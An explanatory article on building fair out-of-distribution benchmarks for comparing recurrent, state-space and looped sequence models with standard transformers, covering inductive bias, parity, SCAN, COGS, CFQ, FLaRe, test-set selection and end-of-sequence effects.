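# Fair out-of-distribution benchmarks for comparing sequence models with standard transformers

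## What an architecture comparison out of distribution measures

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a string of symbols (tokens), such as words, digits, chess moves or bits, and outputs a label or another string. Most of today's large language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and researchers keep proposing alternatives. They often argue that a new design shares some structure with the task, such as a memory that changes step by step, and so should do better when the test data differ from the training data.

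Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from one that differs in a stated way. For example, training on strings of up to 40 tokens and testing on strings of 41 to 500 is an OOD test, and accuracy on it is called length generalization. Matching an architecture to a dataset is still largely trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), so an argument that an architecture's structure suits a dataset needs support from an experiment, which is easy to get wrong.

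### The standard transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. For position $j$ it computes a score $s_{ij}$ against every position $i$, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average:

$$\sum_i w_{ij} V x_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}}}$$

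Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $V$ is a learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Language models usually add a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the model needs a positional encoding to represent each token's place in the sequence. Encodings behave very differently on strings longer than any in training, so calling the baseline a "transformer" does not fully describe it.

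"Standard transformer" here means an attention model of fixed depth with separate weights in each layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model applies the same weights at every position, and that its number of successive computing steps grows with the number of layers, not with the length of the string. A six-layer model makes six rounds whether the string has ten tokens or ten thousand. This makes it fast on parallel hardware, but it also makes people suspicious of it on tasks that seem to need one update per token.

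### What the rival families build in

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads the string one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the same function $g$ at every step. As Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, everything the network will need later must pass through this state, whereas attention can go back and recompute from the whole context. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an RNN with gates, learned switches that control how much of its memory to keep, overwrite or output.

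State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size state forward, but they update it with a mostly linear recurrence, which lets the hardware process many steps in parallel. Most existing state-space models fail to generalize to longer sequences on state tracking (updating a hidden state through a series of operations and reporting the result). Ebrahimi and colleagues cite work that fixes this by using a full transition matrix that depends on the current token, as in $h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}$.

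Other designs give an RNN an external memory. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained a Stack-RNN that can push an item, pop one or leave the stack alone, and a Tape-RNN that can write to a tape and move along it. A stack returns the most recent item first, which is the order needed to match nested brackets.

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped or universal transformer, keeps attention but applies the same block or blocks repeatedly. It builds in the assumption that the solution is one operation repeated, and it can in principle run more iterations on a harder input. Hierarchical recurrent models combine recurrent modules that update at different rates, with a fast module updating several times for each update of a slow one. They build in a division between an overall plan and its detailed execution.

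### Inductive bias

Any number can follow 2, 4, 6, 8 under some rule, though most people say 10. The formula $2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for every value of $c$, and its fifth term is $10 + 24c$, which can be any number. Delétang and colleagues use this series to illustrate that data alone never single out a rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well.

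Papers differ on which sources of bias the term "inductive bias" covers. Delétang and colleagues count the architecture, the training method and the initial distribution of the weights as separate contributors. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reserves the term for the architecture and calls the optimizer's contribution "implicit bias". The broad sense is more useful for benchmarks, because a trained network shows only the combined effect and the experimenter has to separate the contributions. The distinction between architecture and optimizer may not even be sharp, since *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that changing the model's parameterization could achieve whatever a choice of optimizer achieves.

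*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) measures such preferences directly. It trains networks on a single example, a string of $l$ a's that maps to $l$ b's, and then tests them on nearby lengths. A network could learn either to output one b for each a or to output the same $l$ b's every time. At every $l$, over 97% of the transformer runs (one-layer encoder and decoder, sinusoidal positional encoding) memorized the fixed output. LSTMs without attention counted in all 100 runs at $l = 40$, in 7% of runs at $l = 20$ and in none at $l = 10$. The LSTM's bias toward counting therefore depends on the data as well as on the architecture. Transformers can also come closer than LSTMs to the rule a person would want. On a task where the networks could learn to output either the middle symbol of a nested string or the symbol at a fixed position, 69% of transformer runs followed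 the middle-symbol rule perfectly, against 30% for an LSTM with attention.

### Two rules for parity

In the parity task, a model must decide whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even. It can do this by keeping a single bit of memory and flipping it at every 1, or by counting the 1s and then looking up whether that count is even.

Suppose the training strings have at most 40 bits, and the second rule's lookup table covers counts from 0 to 40. The two rules then agree on every possible training string, so no ID test set, however large, can distinguish them. On a string with 57 ones, the flipping rule still outputs "odd", but the table has no entry, so the network outputs whatever its feed-forward layer produces for a count of 57.

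Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain why the feed-forward layer in a one-layer model can't learn evenness itself rather than a table. Each additional 1 must reverse the answer, but a fixed number of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) can bend the output only a limited number of times. With $h$ such units, no setting of the weights in the models they study computes parity exactly for strings longer than $h + 1$.

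Liu and colleagues looked for the counting rule in trained networks. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on random strings of length 100, with the correct state as a target after every token, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% in-distribution accuracy on parity. Then they changed how often 1s occur while keeping the task the same. Accuracy fell as the frequency moved away from one half, and the failures occurred at counts of 1s that training had not covered. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings, and randomly shifting the positions during training only partly fixed this. An LSTM stayed perfect throughout. These results are good evidence that the transformers count, though Liu and colleagues present counting as one possible explanation and did not examine the internals of the parity networks to confirm it.

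*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on every string. In practice, agreement on a training set doesn't meet this condition, because there are $2^{100}$ bit strings of length 100 and a training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

### The claim as a counterfactual

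Stated carefully, the claim for a new architecture is a counterfactual: change the architecture, hold everything else fixed, and OOD accuracy rises. Write $A$ for the standard transformer, $B$ for the rival, $\pi$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data and $s$ for the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(B, \pi, D, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(A, \pi, D, s)\big]$$

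and the claim is that $\Delta > 0$. The awkward term is $\pi$. A learning rate that suits $A$ may ruin $B$, so holding the procedure fixed has to mean equal effort in searching for good settings, which need not lead to equal settings.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, come close to running this counterfactual. They tuned a standard transformer for each task, replaced its fixed non-linear functions with learned curves, froze the curves, and retrained from scratch with the baseline's settings. On a copying task with training strings of 2 to 10 tokens, the baseline failed completely on longer strings. A positional encoding called ALiBi helped, and adding learned curves to ALiBi helped further. However, they fitted the curves on lengths up to 15, which put some information about longer strings into the architecture itself, so the gain at lengths 16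 to 20 is better evidence of out-of-distribution generalization. Many of the improved architectures also did worse than the standard transformer on other algorithmic tasks. A value of $\Delta$ therefore applies to a particular architecture on a particular task, and a positive value on copying is not evidence of a better sequence model in general.

### Representing, finding and preferring a solution

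"This architecture solves parity" can mean that some setting of its weights computes parity, that ordinary training reaches such a setting, or that training reaches one even though a shortcut fits the training data just as well. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another.

Claims about what an architecture can represent require proof, and the conditions of each proof matter. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can compute parity for a chosen input length, using a feed-forward part that grows with that length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no fixed one-layer transformer can compute parity at all lengths. They also construct a four-layer transformer that can, with ordinary softmax attention and a positional encoding that does not depend on the length of the string. So the standard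 transformer's trouble with longer parity strings is not, in general, an inability to represent the answer.

Training may fail to find a solution that an architecture can express. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers with rotary positional encoding on up to 65,536 examples per task. They report that on parity the transformers fail to fit even the training data, which suggests an optimization problem. The apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues' 99% most likely comes from the training signal, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state after every token. Ebrahimi and colleagues varied this signal. Given only the final answer, their six-layer transformer learned parity on mixed lengths up to 10 but not up to 20. Given the running answer at every token, it learned lengths up to 30 with about 11,700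 examples. Their LSTM needed 64 examples to learn lengths up to 20 from final answers alone. All of these results are in-distribution, so part of recurrence's advantage on this task appears before any shift in the data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* suggests that recurrent networks have a similar problem, since gradient training may be unable to reach some functions that an RNN can express because the learning signal vanishes.

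Zhu and Chiang measure the fraction of a bounded region of weight settings that solves a task exactly at length $n$. This measure falls between whether a model can represent a solution and whether training finds one. The fraction stays constant as $n$ grows for returning the first bit of a string, shrinks like $1/(n \log n)$ for deciding whether 1s are in the majority, and shrinks like $1/n^3$ for returning the bit at a requested position. Mean accuracy at ten times the training length followed the same order, at 100%, 83% and 60%. The match is only suggestive, because adding a sinusoidal encoding made the fraction for the majority task shrink faster without hurting accuracy, and the analysis covers only single-layer models.

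An OOD test is meant to measure which solutions an architecture prefers. Some of that preference exists before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that an LSTM with random weights computes parity on five-bit strings over 60,000 times more often than a randomly drawn Boolean function does. Random transformers favor functions whose output depends on few of the input bits, and parity depends on all of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues found signs of preference in trained networks too. They added up the examples needed to learn addition modulo 5 separately at each length, then divided by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that training at one length helps at the others. LSTMs reached such ratios when the training format suited them. Transformers stayed near 1 or below, with a low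 of 0.28, as if they were learning a separate solution for each length. The cases with high ratios were also the ones that generalized to longer strings.

In a benchmark, OOD accuracy therefore means little without ID accuracy beside it. If a model fails on both, its OOD failure does not show that it favors a shortcut, because it never learned any solution in training.

Even with that settled, each later decision can make a comparison misleading. The task may suit the new architecture so well that the result is predictable in advance. Choosing among trained models by their OOD test scores in effect turns the test set into training data. Extra tuning, parameters or compute for the new design can each produce a gap, and if the design comes with a new training procedure, the procedure may be responsible for the gain. The scoring method also affects what the comparison measures. Delétang and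 colleagues report the best of 10 seeds as their main result, which is sensible for testing whether training can find a solution, but a claim that an architecture tends to learn that solution depends on how many of the 10 runs found it.

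## Choosing the shift and the tasks

A comparison measures different properties of an architecture depending on how the test data differ from the training data. A network that carries a state reliably through a thousand steps may still process a familiar word incorrectly in an unfamiliar position. Designers therefore have to state what changes between training and test and check that nothing else does, which is difficult.

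### Kinds of shift

Length is the easiest property to change. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands that the model must translate into actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. One of the paper's tests trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tests on the rest, which need 24 to 48. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. "Length" here means the number of actions in the output. No command has more than nine words, and the four-word "jump around left thrice" already takes 24 actions.

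This test changes more than length. The 25-action command joins two types of phrase that never occur together in training, so it also tests new combinations. Supplying the correct output length raised the best network's accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%, so part of what the test measures is whether a model ends its output at the right point.

Deeper nesting puts phrases inside phrases of the same type more times than in training. In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), the model must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Training sentences nest to depth 2 at most, as in "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table". Test sentences range from depth 3, as in "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", to depth 12. Each level also adds words, so a failure may come from depth or from length. Bracket strings can separate the two, since ()()() and ((())) both have six symbols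 but differ in depth.

Tests of compositional generalization measure accuracy on new combinations of parts that were seen separately in training. In SCAN, a network can be trained on "jump" only on its own, along with "run twice", "walk twice" and similar commands, and then tested on "jump twice". In COGS, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog").

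COGS has 21 such types of generalization, and some are harder than others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) separates lexical cases, where the model only has to put a known word into a known sentence template, from structural cases, where the sentence structure is new. Only three of the 21 types are structural: the two kinds of deeper nesting, and modified subjects such as "The cake on the table burned" when the training data has only modified objects. Each type has 1,000 test items, so a model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%.

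### Measuring how new the combinations are

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) quantifies how new the combinations in a test set are. For example, training might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets have the same parts, called atoms, but combine them differently, and the combinations are called compounds. The paper's dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), holds 239,357 such questions, each with a database query that the model must produce. A program generated every question from 443 rules and recorded which ones it used, so the atoms are the individual rules and the compounds are combinations of rule applications.

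To compare two frequency distributions, they use the Chernoff coefficient, and define divergence as one minus it:

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. Identical distributions give 0 and distributions with nothing in common give 1. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ for atoms and $\alpha = 0.1$ for compounds. With the smaller value, the divergence depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, a compound that makes up half of both sets adds 0.5 to the sum. If it makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set, it still adds 0.34 with $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 0.07 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

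An algorithm builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding questions one at a time, choosing each one to keep both divergences near their targets. The atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. The compound divergence can take any value on a scale that *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) describes as running from 0 for a random split to 0.7 for the hardest one.

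Some splits that look strict barely change the combinations, as measured by compound divergence. On CFQ, placing each query pattern in either the training or the test set, but not both, gives a divergence of only 0.008, and splitting by output length gives 0.176. Across splits, compound divergence also accounted for most of the variation in the accuracy of Keysers and colleagues' three baseline models ($R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88), while the ratio of training to test lengths accounted for little (0.11 to 0.22). But the method needs a record of the rules behind each example, which ordinary text lacks.

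### Changed frequencies and natural shifts

A designer can also keep length and vocabulary fixed and change how often symbols occur, as Liu and colleagues did when they varied the share of 1s in parity strings. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, made a similar change in a task whose answer is the middle symbol of a mirror-image string. The middle symbol was also the rarest in training, as in aabaa, but the most common in the test, as in babab. Such shifts are good at exposing counting shortcuts because they leave few other explanations for a failure.

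Natural shifts come from how people collected the data. The WILDS collection includes product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews, BOSS includes sentiment classifiers trained on reviews and tested on tweets, and WOODS includes sensor recordings from devices absent from training. These shifts are closer to deployment conditions than synthetic shifts are, but they are much worse at isolating an architectural property. A new reviewer may differ in vocabulary, length, topic and standards all at once, and nobody can write down the rule that links text to rating. A better score on tweets is useful, but it doesn't show that recurrence or a stack produced the improvement in the way its designers intended. Evidence for that has to come mostly from synthetic tasks.

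### What a shifted test must satisfy

Each task needs a rule that determines the right answer, and the training data have to support that rule. Questions that leave the rule open, like the number series in the previous section, show a learner's inductive bias, but no answer to them is wrong.

Some well-known test items come close to this situation. COGS contains only one training sentence with "hedgehog", but many in which other nouns appear as both subjects and objects, so the data support treating "hedgehog" the same way. The support for modified subjects is weaker. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, so a learner that allowed modifiers only in objects would fit every sentence. Kim and Linzen justify the item by arguing that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position either, and still learn the general rule. That is reasonable if the goal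 is humanlike language learning, but if the goal is to test generalization from the data alone, the item partly tests whether the learner shares a human bias.

SCAN's "jump" test has a related weakness, because a verb that occurs only alone in training gives little evidence that it combines with anything. Wilson and Frank found that every type of network they tried generalized consistently to held-out verb-modifier pairs on a SCAN task, but only when the verb had occurred with other modifiers in training. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues more broadly that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

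Some person or system should also be able to solve the task. Kim and Linzen cite experiments in which children under three used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it eight times in the active. There is no such evidence for sentences nested twelve deep, and Lake and Baroni concede that people might not manage very long action sequences. In these cases, a hand-written program can be used instead. *Attend or Perish* (2025), for example, supplies a solver for each of its six algorithmic tasks. But a solver shows only that the answer is well defined. A learner that reaches the answer from the same training data, as an LSTM does on parity, is stronger evidence that the task can be solved.

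A score means little without the score that guessing would get. *Attend or Perish* trained a transformer with the Llama-3.2-1B design (rotary positional encoding) from scratch. Out of distribution, it scored 0% on five tasks and 50.2% on the sixth. The answer to the sixth task is the value of a one-bit register after a series of instructions, so guessing would do as well, and the 50.2% isn't evidence of partial success.

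Trivial strategies can also beat guessing by a wide margin. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) gives the example of strings with $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. A common metric scores only the steps after the first b, where the next symbol is predictable. A model that cannot count and always predicts another b gets only the end marker wrong, so its accuracy at $n = 1000$ is 99.9%.

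Finally, difficulty should increase in steps, because scores that are all zero, like the five above, or all perfect can't be used to rank architectures. Length, depth and compound divergence can all be graded. Keysers and colleagues raised the divergence in steps of 0.1 and found that their models stayed near 100% on SCAN up to about 0.2 before dropping. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, in which agents were ranked on subsets of tasks. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks kept the rank correlation with the full benchmark above 0.87 even in the worst case, provided the benchmark had enough such tasks. With randomly chosen subsets, the correlation fell as low as −0.19.

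The steps also need to extend far enough. In their survey of earlier work, Lan and colleagues describe an LSTM that learned balanced brackets from strings up to length 50 and did well up to length 100, which the researchers who trained it considered a success. Others later tested LSTMs on longer strings and found errors before length 1,000. A test should continue until the best model fails, or until the test's designers can prove that the model won't fail.

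### Construct validity and the dispute over recognition

A test has construct validity if it measures the property people use it to make claims about. A task can meet every condition above and still lack construct validity.

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages (sets of strings) by the kind of machine that can recognize them by accepting or rejecting strings. Machines with a finite number of states recognize the regular languages, adding a stack lets them recognize the context-free languages, and more powerful machines recognize the higher classes. Delétang and colleagues used this hierarchy to predict which architectures would generalize to longer strings, but they trained networks on transduction (mapping strings to strings) rather than recognition.

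Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that such experiments give evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages. They say one can either restate the claim in terms of functions, or keep it and train networks as recognizers instead. They did the second and released the resulting data for 18 languages as a benchmark called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition).

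The objection is correct about the theory, but it has limited consequences for comparing architectures. If a Stack-RNN reverses long strings and a transformer fails to, the two still differ on string reversal. However, the task can no longer be labelled "context-free", so the result doesn't justify predictions about other context-free tasks. The objection doesn't affect tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as parity.

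FLaRe's method for generating data is useful whichever side one takes. It labels each example "in the language" or "not in the language" with equal probability, so guessing scores 50%. For an example in the language, it then picks a length uniformly from those at which the language has any strings, and draws a string of that length.

For regular languages, the drawing works by walking through a finite automaton, a set of states connected by transitions that each emit a symbol. An unguided walk would stop at unpredictable lengths. So the generator needs $w(q, i)$, the probability that a walk now in state $q$ will emit exactly $i$ more symbols and then stop. In essence, it builds this up from short lengths:

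$$w(q,0) = \rho(q), \qquad w(q,i) = \sum_{q \to r} p(q \to r)\, w(r, i-1)$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the probability of stopping in state $q$ and $p(q \to r)$ the probability of a transition to state $r$. With $i$ symbols left to emit, the generator takes each transition with probability $p(q \to r)\,w(r,i-1)/w(q,i)$ and always ends on time. Butoi and colleagues compute the equivalent quantities for all lengths up to 500 in one pass.

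Good negative examples are harder to make than positive ones, because a random string is usually so unlike a member of the language that a model can reject it on superficial grounds. FLaRe therefore uses random strings for only half of its attempts. For the other half, it takes a positive example and makes random edits, usually very few, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. A membership test then discards any string that is still in the language. In Parity, for example, replacing a single 0 with a 1 reverses the correct answer but barely changes the string.

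Small edits won't expose every shortcut, however. For example, a model meant to recognize balanced brackets of one type might only check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Any single edit to a balanced string makes these numbers unequal, so the model correctly rejects every negative example made with one edit. It also rejects about seven in eight random strings of length 40. Exposing this shortcut requires strings like `)(()`, which has equal numbers of each bracket but closes one too early. General-purpose negatives are a good default, but designers should also add negatives that target suspected shortcuts.

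Output format can also make a benchmark less valid. COGS is meant to test whether a model computes meanings, but it scores the exact formula the model writes. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that three incidental details of these formulas have a large effect on performance. This could happen, for example, because the formulas name each entity after the position of its word in the sentence, so a cat at position 1 becomes $x_1$. Longer test sentences can then require position numbers that the model has rarely or never written, even if it has computed the meaning correctly.

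### A measured bias depends on the alternatives

Three studies with similar methods reached three different conclusions about whether transformers tend to learn hierarchical rules, which follow the nested structure of the input, or linear rules, which follow the order of its symbols.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained on four strings, in which a symbol sits between two runs of four identical symbols, as in aaaabaaaa → b. The hierarchical rule outputs the middle symbol and the linear rule outputs the fifth, so they agree on these strings but disagree at other lengths. Of the transformer runs, 69% followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and none followed the linear rule, while every run of a convolutional network followed the linear rule. They concluded that transformers have a hierarchical bias.

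Wilson and Frank noticed that a third rule, outputting the rarest symbol that occurs, fits the same four examples. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings the rarest symbol was always the middle one, so a network that counted symbols would have been classified as hierarchical. Wilson and Frank kept the architectures and settings (sinusoidal positional encoding for the transformer) and moved the rarest symbol away from the middle.

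| Test string | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaabaa | a | b | b |

Only strings like the lower two distinguish the middle-symbol rule from the counting rule. When the test included such strings, 79% of transformer runs followed the counting rule perfectly and none followed the hierarchical one.

They then tried to induce a hierarchical preference with richer training data. When they trained on 40 mirror-image strings of several lengths, all 100 transformer runs counted. When they made short strings more frequent than long ones, as a recursive process would, 95% still counted. Adding brackets that marked the nesting reduced the share of runs that counted perfectly to 70% or 18%, depending on the mix of lengths, but no run became perfectly hierarchical.

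Petty and Frank (2021) used four English tasks in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. In one, the network turns statements into questions. For "The president who can smile will lead", the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Will the president who can smile lead?"), while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary ("Can the president who smile will lead?"). The training data contained no questions whose subject had a clause like "who can smile", so both rules fitted it. The other tasks covered verb agreement, the placement of "not", and who "himself" refers to.

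The transformers had three layers and an unspecified positional encoding. No model produced whole questions correctly in the shifted test, so Petty and Frank scored only the first word, which is enough to distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one. The median transformer chose the word that fits the hierarchical rule 0.03% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best kind of recurrent network. On agreement and negation, both transformers and recurrent networks followed linear rules. On the task involving "himself", transformers again followed the linear rule, while LSTMs without attention reached a median of 65.8% hierarchical answers.

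These results contradict each other less than the verdicts suggest. "Linear" means a fixed position in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's task and "the first auxiliary" or "the nearest noun" in Petty and Frank's. A transformer may well prefer the middle symbol to the fifth, the rarest symbol to the middle one, and the first auxiliary to the main one. Each experiment measures a preference for one rule over particular rivals on particular data, so none of them could have established a general "hierarchical bias". Researchers should report such results as preferences between specific rules on specific data. Before testing, they should list every simple rule they can think of that fits the training data and, for each pair, include test items on which the two rules give different answers.

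Even then, a network may follow a rule that nobody listed. Another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks tests whether a network that has learned "thrice" for some symbols will triple the output for new ones. They count only A A A as a compositional answer to "thrice a". Wilson and Frank point out that B B A is also built from the parts of the input if "thrice" has come to mean "two other symbols, then the usual one". They found many responses that matched neither of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's categories.

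### Why one task cannot carry a general claim

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used published scores to test how model rankings change with the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four. Among more than 55 models, these 70 choices produced six winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. On Long Range Arena, a suite for comparing efficient transformers on long inputs, the model with the best average did not come first on any of the tasks they list. Leaving out ListOps, a task of nested list operations, put another model on top.

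Task formats can unintentionally favor an architecture. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve the relation between two or more sequences, which suits a model whose attention can compare them directly. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) addresses this concern for time-series classification and proposes choosing a small set of datasets that preserves the rankings of a large one. This saves compute, but a set that preserves the ranking of existing models may omit the tasks on which a new architecture would perform differently.

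These studies compare finished models that differ in many ways. Teney and colleagues isolated the architecture by comparing models that differ only in their learned curves. They also took the design fitted to each task and trained it on the other tasks. To keep the curves from adapting to one set of weights, they trained eight models in parallel with shared curves, and fitted the curves on data that was not used to train the weights.

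Across Teney and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, the best architecture for a task was usually the one fitted to it. Benefits carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed, and many of the specialized designs did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks. For language, token accuracy on a collection of simple children's stories changed by only −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points across model sizes, but the designs transferred well between datasets. A large gain on one algorithmic task therefore quite likely reflects specialization and gives little reason to expect a gain on another. The models were small, and Teney and colleagues allow that architectural effects may vanish with more data.

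The proponents of a new architecture usually choose the tasks, and they choose ones that suit it. Models with a stack do well on nested brackets and recurrent models do well on parity, so a suite made up of such tasks would confirm what the designers already knew. A fair suite should also include tasks on which theory predicts the transformer will do better.

Copying is an obvious candidate task for models with a fixed-size state. After reading a string of $n$ tokens drawn from $k$ symbols, a model that must repeat it needs a different state for each of the $k^n$ possible strings. A state of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ values, so copying every string requires $b \ge n \log_2 k$. With eight symbols and 1,000 tokens that is 3,000 bits, and the requirement grows with length. A transformer avoids this problem because it keeps a separate vector for every token. The argument does not apply to a Tape-RNN,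 whose memory can grow, or to a recurrent-depth transformer, which has the same attention as the baseline. A better candidate for the recurrent-depth transformer might be a task that needs several different operations in a fixed order, since the baseline's separate weights let each layer do a different job, but that prediction is less certain.

The theory also has to account for the distribution shift. Teney and colleagues' baseline had enough capacity to store longer strings but could not copy them without the ALiBi positional encoding. A copying task therefore favors the transformer out of distribution only if the transformer uses a suitable positional encoding. Otherwise, copying is just another task that the baseline will lose.

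Before training any models, designers should write down which one they expect to win each task and why. If the rival to the transformer wins exactly the tasks that theory predicted it would win, the result supports a claim about that kind of task. If it also wins some tasks it was expected to lose, that is early evidence that it is a better sequence model in general.

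## Selecting models without the test set, and keeping the test set fixed

Training one architecture on one dataset produces many candidate models, because the experimenter saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training) and tries several learning rates and model sizes. To choose which one to report, the experimenter normally uses a validation set, which is kept out of training and comes from the same distribution as the test set. An OOD comparison has no such set unless the benchmark's designers make one. Accuracy on ID validation data may not rank the candidates by OOD accuracy, and choosing on the OOD test set lets information about that set influence which model is reported.

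### What early stopping did to the COGS baseline

COGS, the sentence-to-formula benchmark from the previous section, has ID validation data but no OOD validation data. Kim and Linzen's transformer, which used an absolute positional encoding (a separate vector for each position in the sequence), scored 35% on the OOD test. They trained it with early stopping, checking the model on ID validation data every 500 steps and ending the run after five checks without improvement. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65%.

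Their best model reached 81%. To achieve this, they also used a fixed learning rate, turned off label smoothing (which trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident) and changed how the model scales word and position vectors before adding them. Changing the scaling alone moved OOD accuracy between 62% and 80%. ID validation accuracy was 100% for every COGS variant they report.

Early stopping on ID accuracy ends the run once that accuracy reaches its ceiling, while OOD accuracy is still climbing. In some runs, the checkpoint it would have picked had less than half of the final OOD accuracy. The original setup was also fragile, since changing the seed from 1 to 2 in the published code resulted in a final accuracy of 2.5%.

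Training time also mattered on PCFG, a benchmark of list operations such as copying a list and then reversing it. On its "productivity" test, which uses longer sequences than training does, the published baseline had 50% accuracy. Csordás and colleagues got 65% from a standard transformer with absolute positional encoding, mainly by training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. A recurrent-depth transformer with relative positional encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute places, reached 85%. Someone comparing that model only with the published baseline would have attributed the 35-point gain to the architecture and encoding, although about 15 points came from longer training. The same changes barely improved accuracy on CFQ's splits with the highest compound divergence, from 19% to 20%.

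COGS has no OOD validation set, so Csordás and colleagues had to look at the OOD test set to discover the problem, and the 81% partly reflects choices they made with that knowledge. Overfitting to the test set is a less likely explanation for the jump from 35% to 65%, because a single decision to keep training leaves very little room to overfit 21,000 items.

Csordás and colleagues also warn against selecting by loss, even on OOD data. The loss for an item is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Suppose a checkpoint gets 4 of 10 items right with $p = 0.7$ and gives the right answer $p = 0.1$ on the other 6. Its mean loss is about 1.5. A later checkpoint gets 6 right with $p = 0.99$ and gives the right answer $p = 0.0001$ on the other 4. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but mean loss rises to about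 3.7, so selecting by loss would keep the earlier, less accurate checkpoint. On both COGS and CFQ, they found that OOD loss and OOD accuracy rose together because the loss on wrong outputs grew faster than the loss on right ones shrank.

### The end-of-sequence problem

A model that writes its output token by token stops by producing a special end-of-sequence token. If no training output has more than 26 actions, that token never occurs after position 27 in training. The model can then learn to stop at familiar positions rather than when it has carried out the command. Such a model stops too early on commands that need more actions, and its output is wrong under exact match even if every action in it is correct.

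In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated this error from errors of content by blocking the end token at test time and cutting each output at the correct length. On SCAN, with training outputs of up to 40 actions, this raised a transformer with sinusoidal (absolute) encoding from 0% to 97%, and an LSTM from 85% to 95%. When they also left the end token out of training, both models reached 100%. At that cutoff, the LSTM's apparent 85-point advantage therefore came almost entirely from when the two models stopped.

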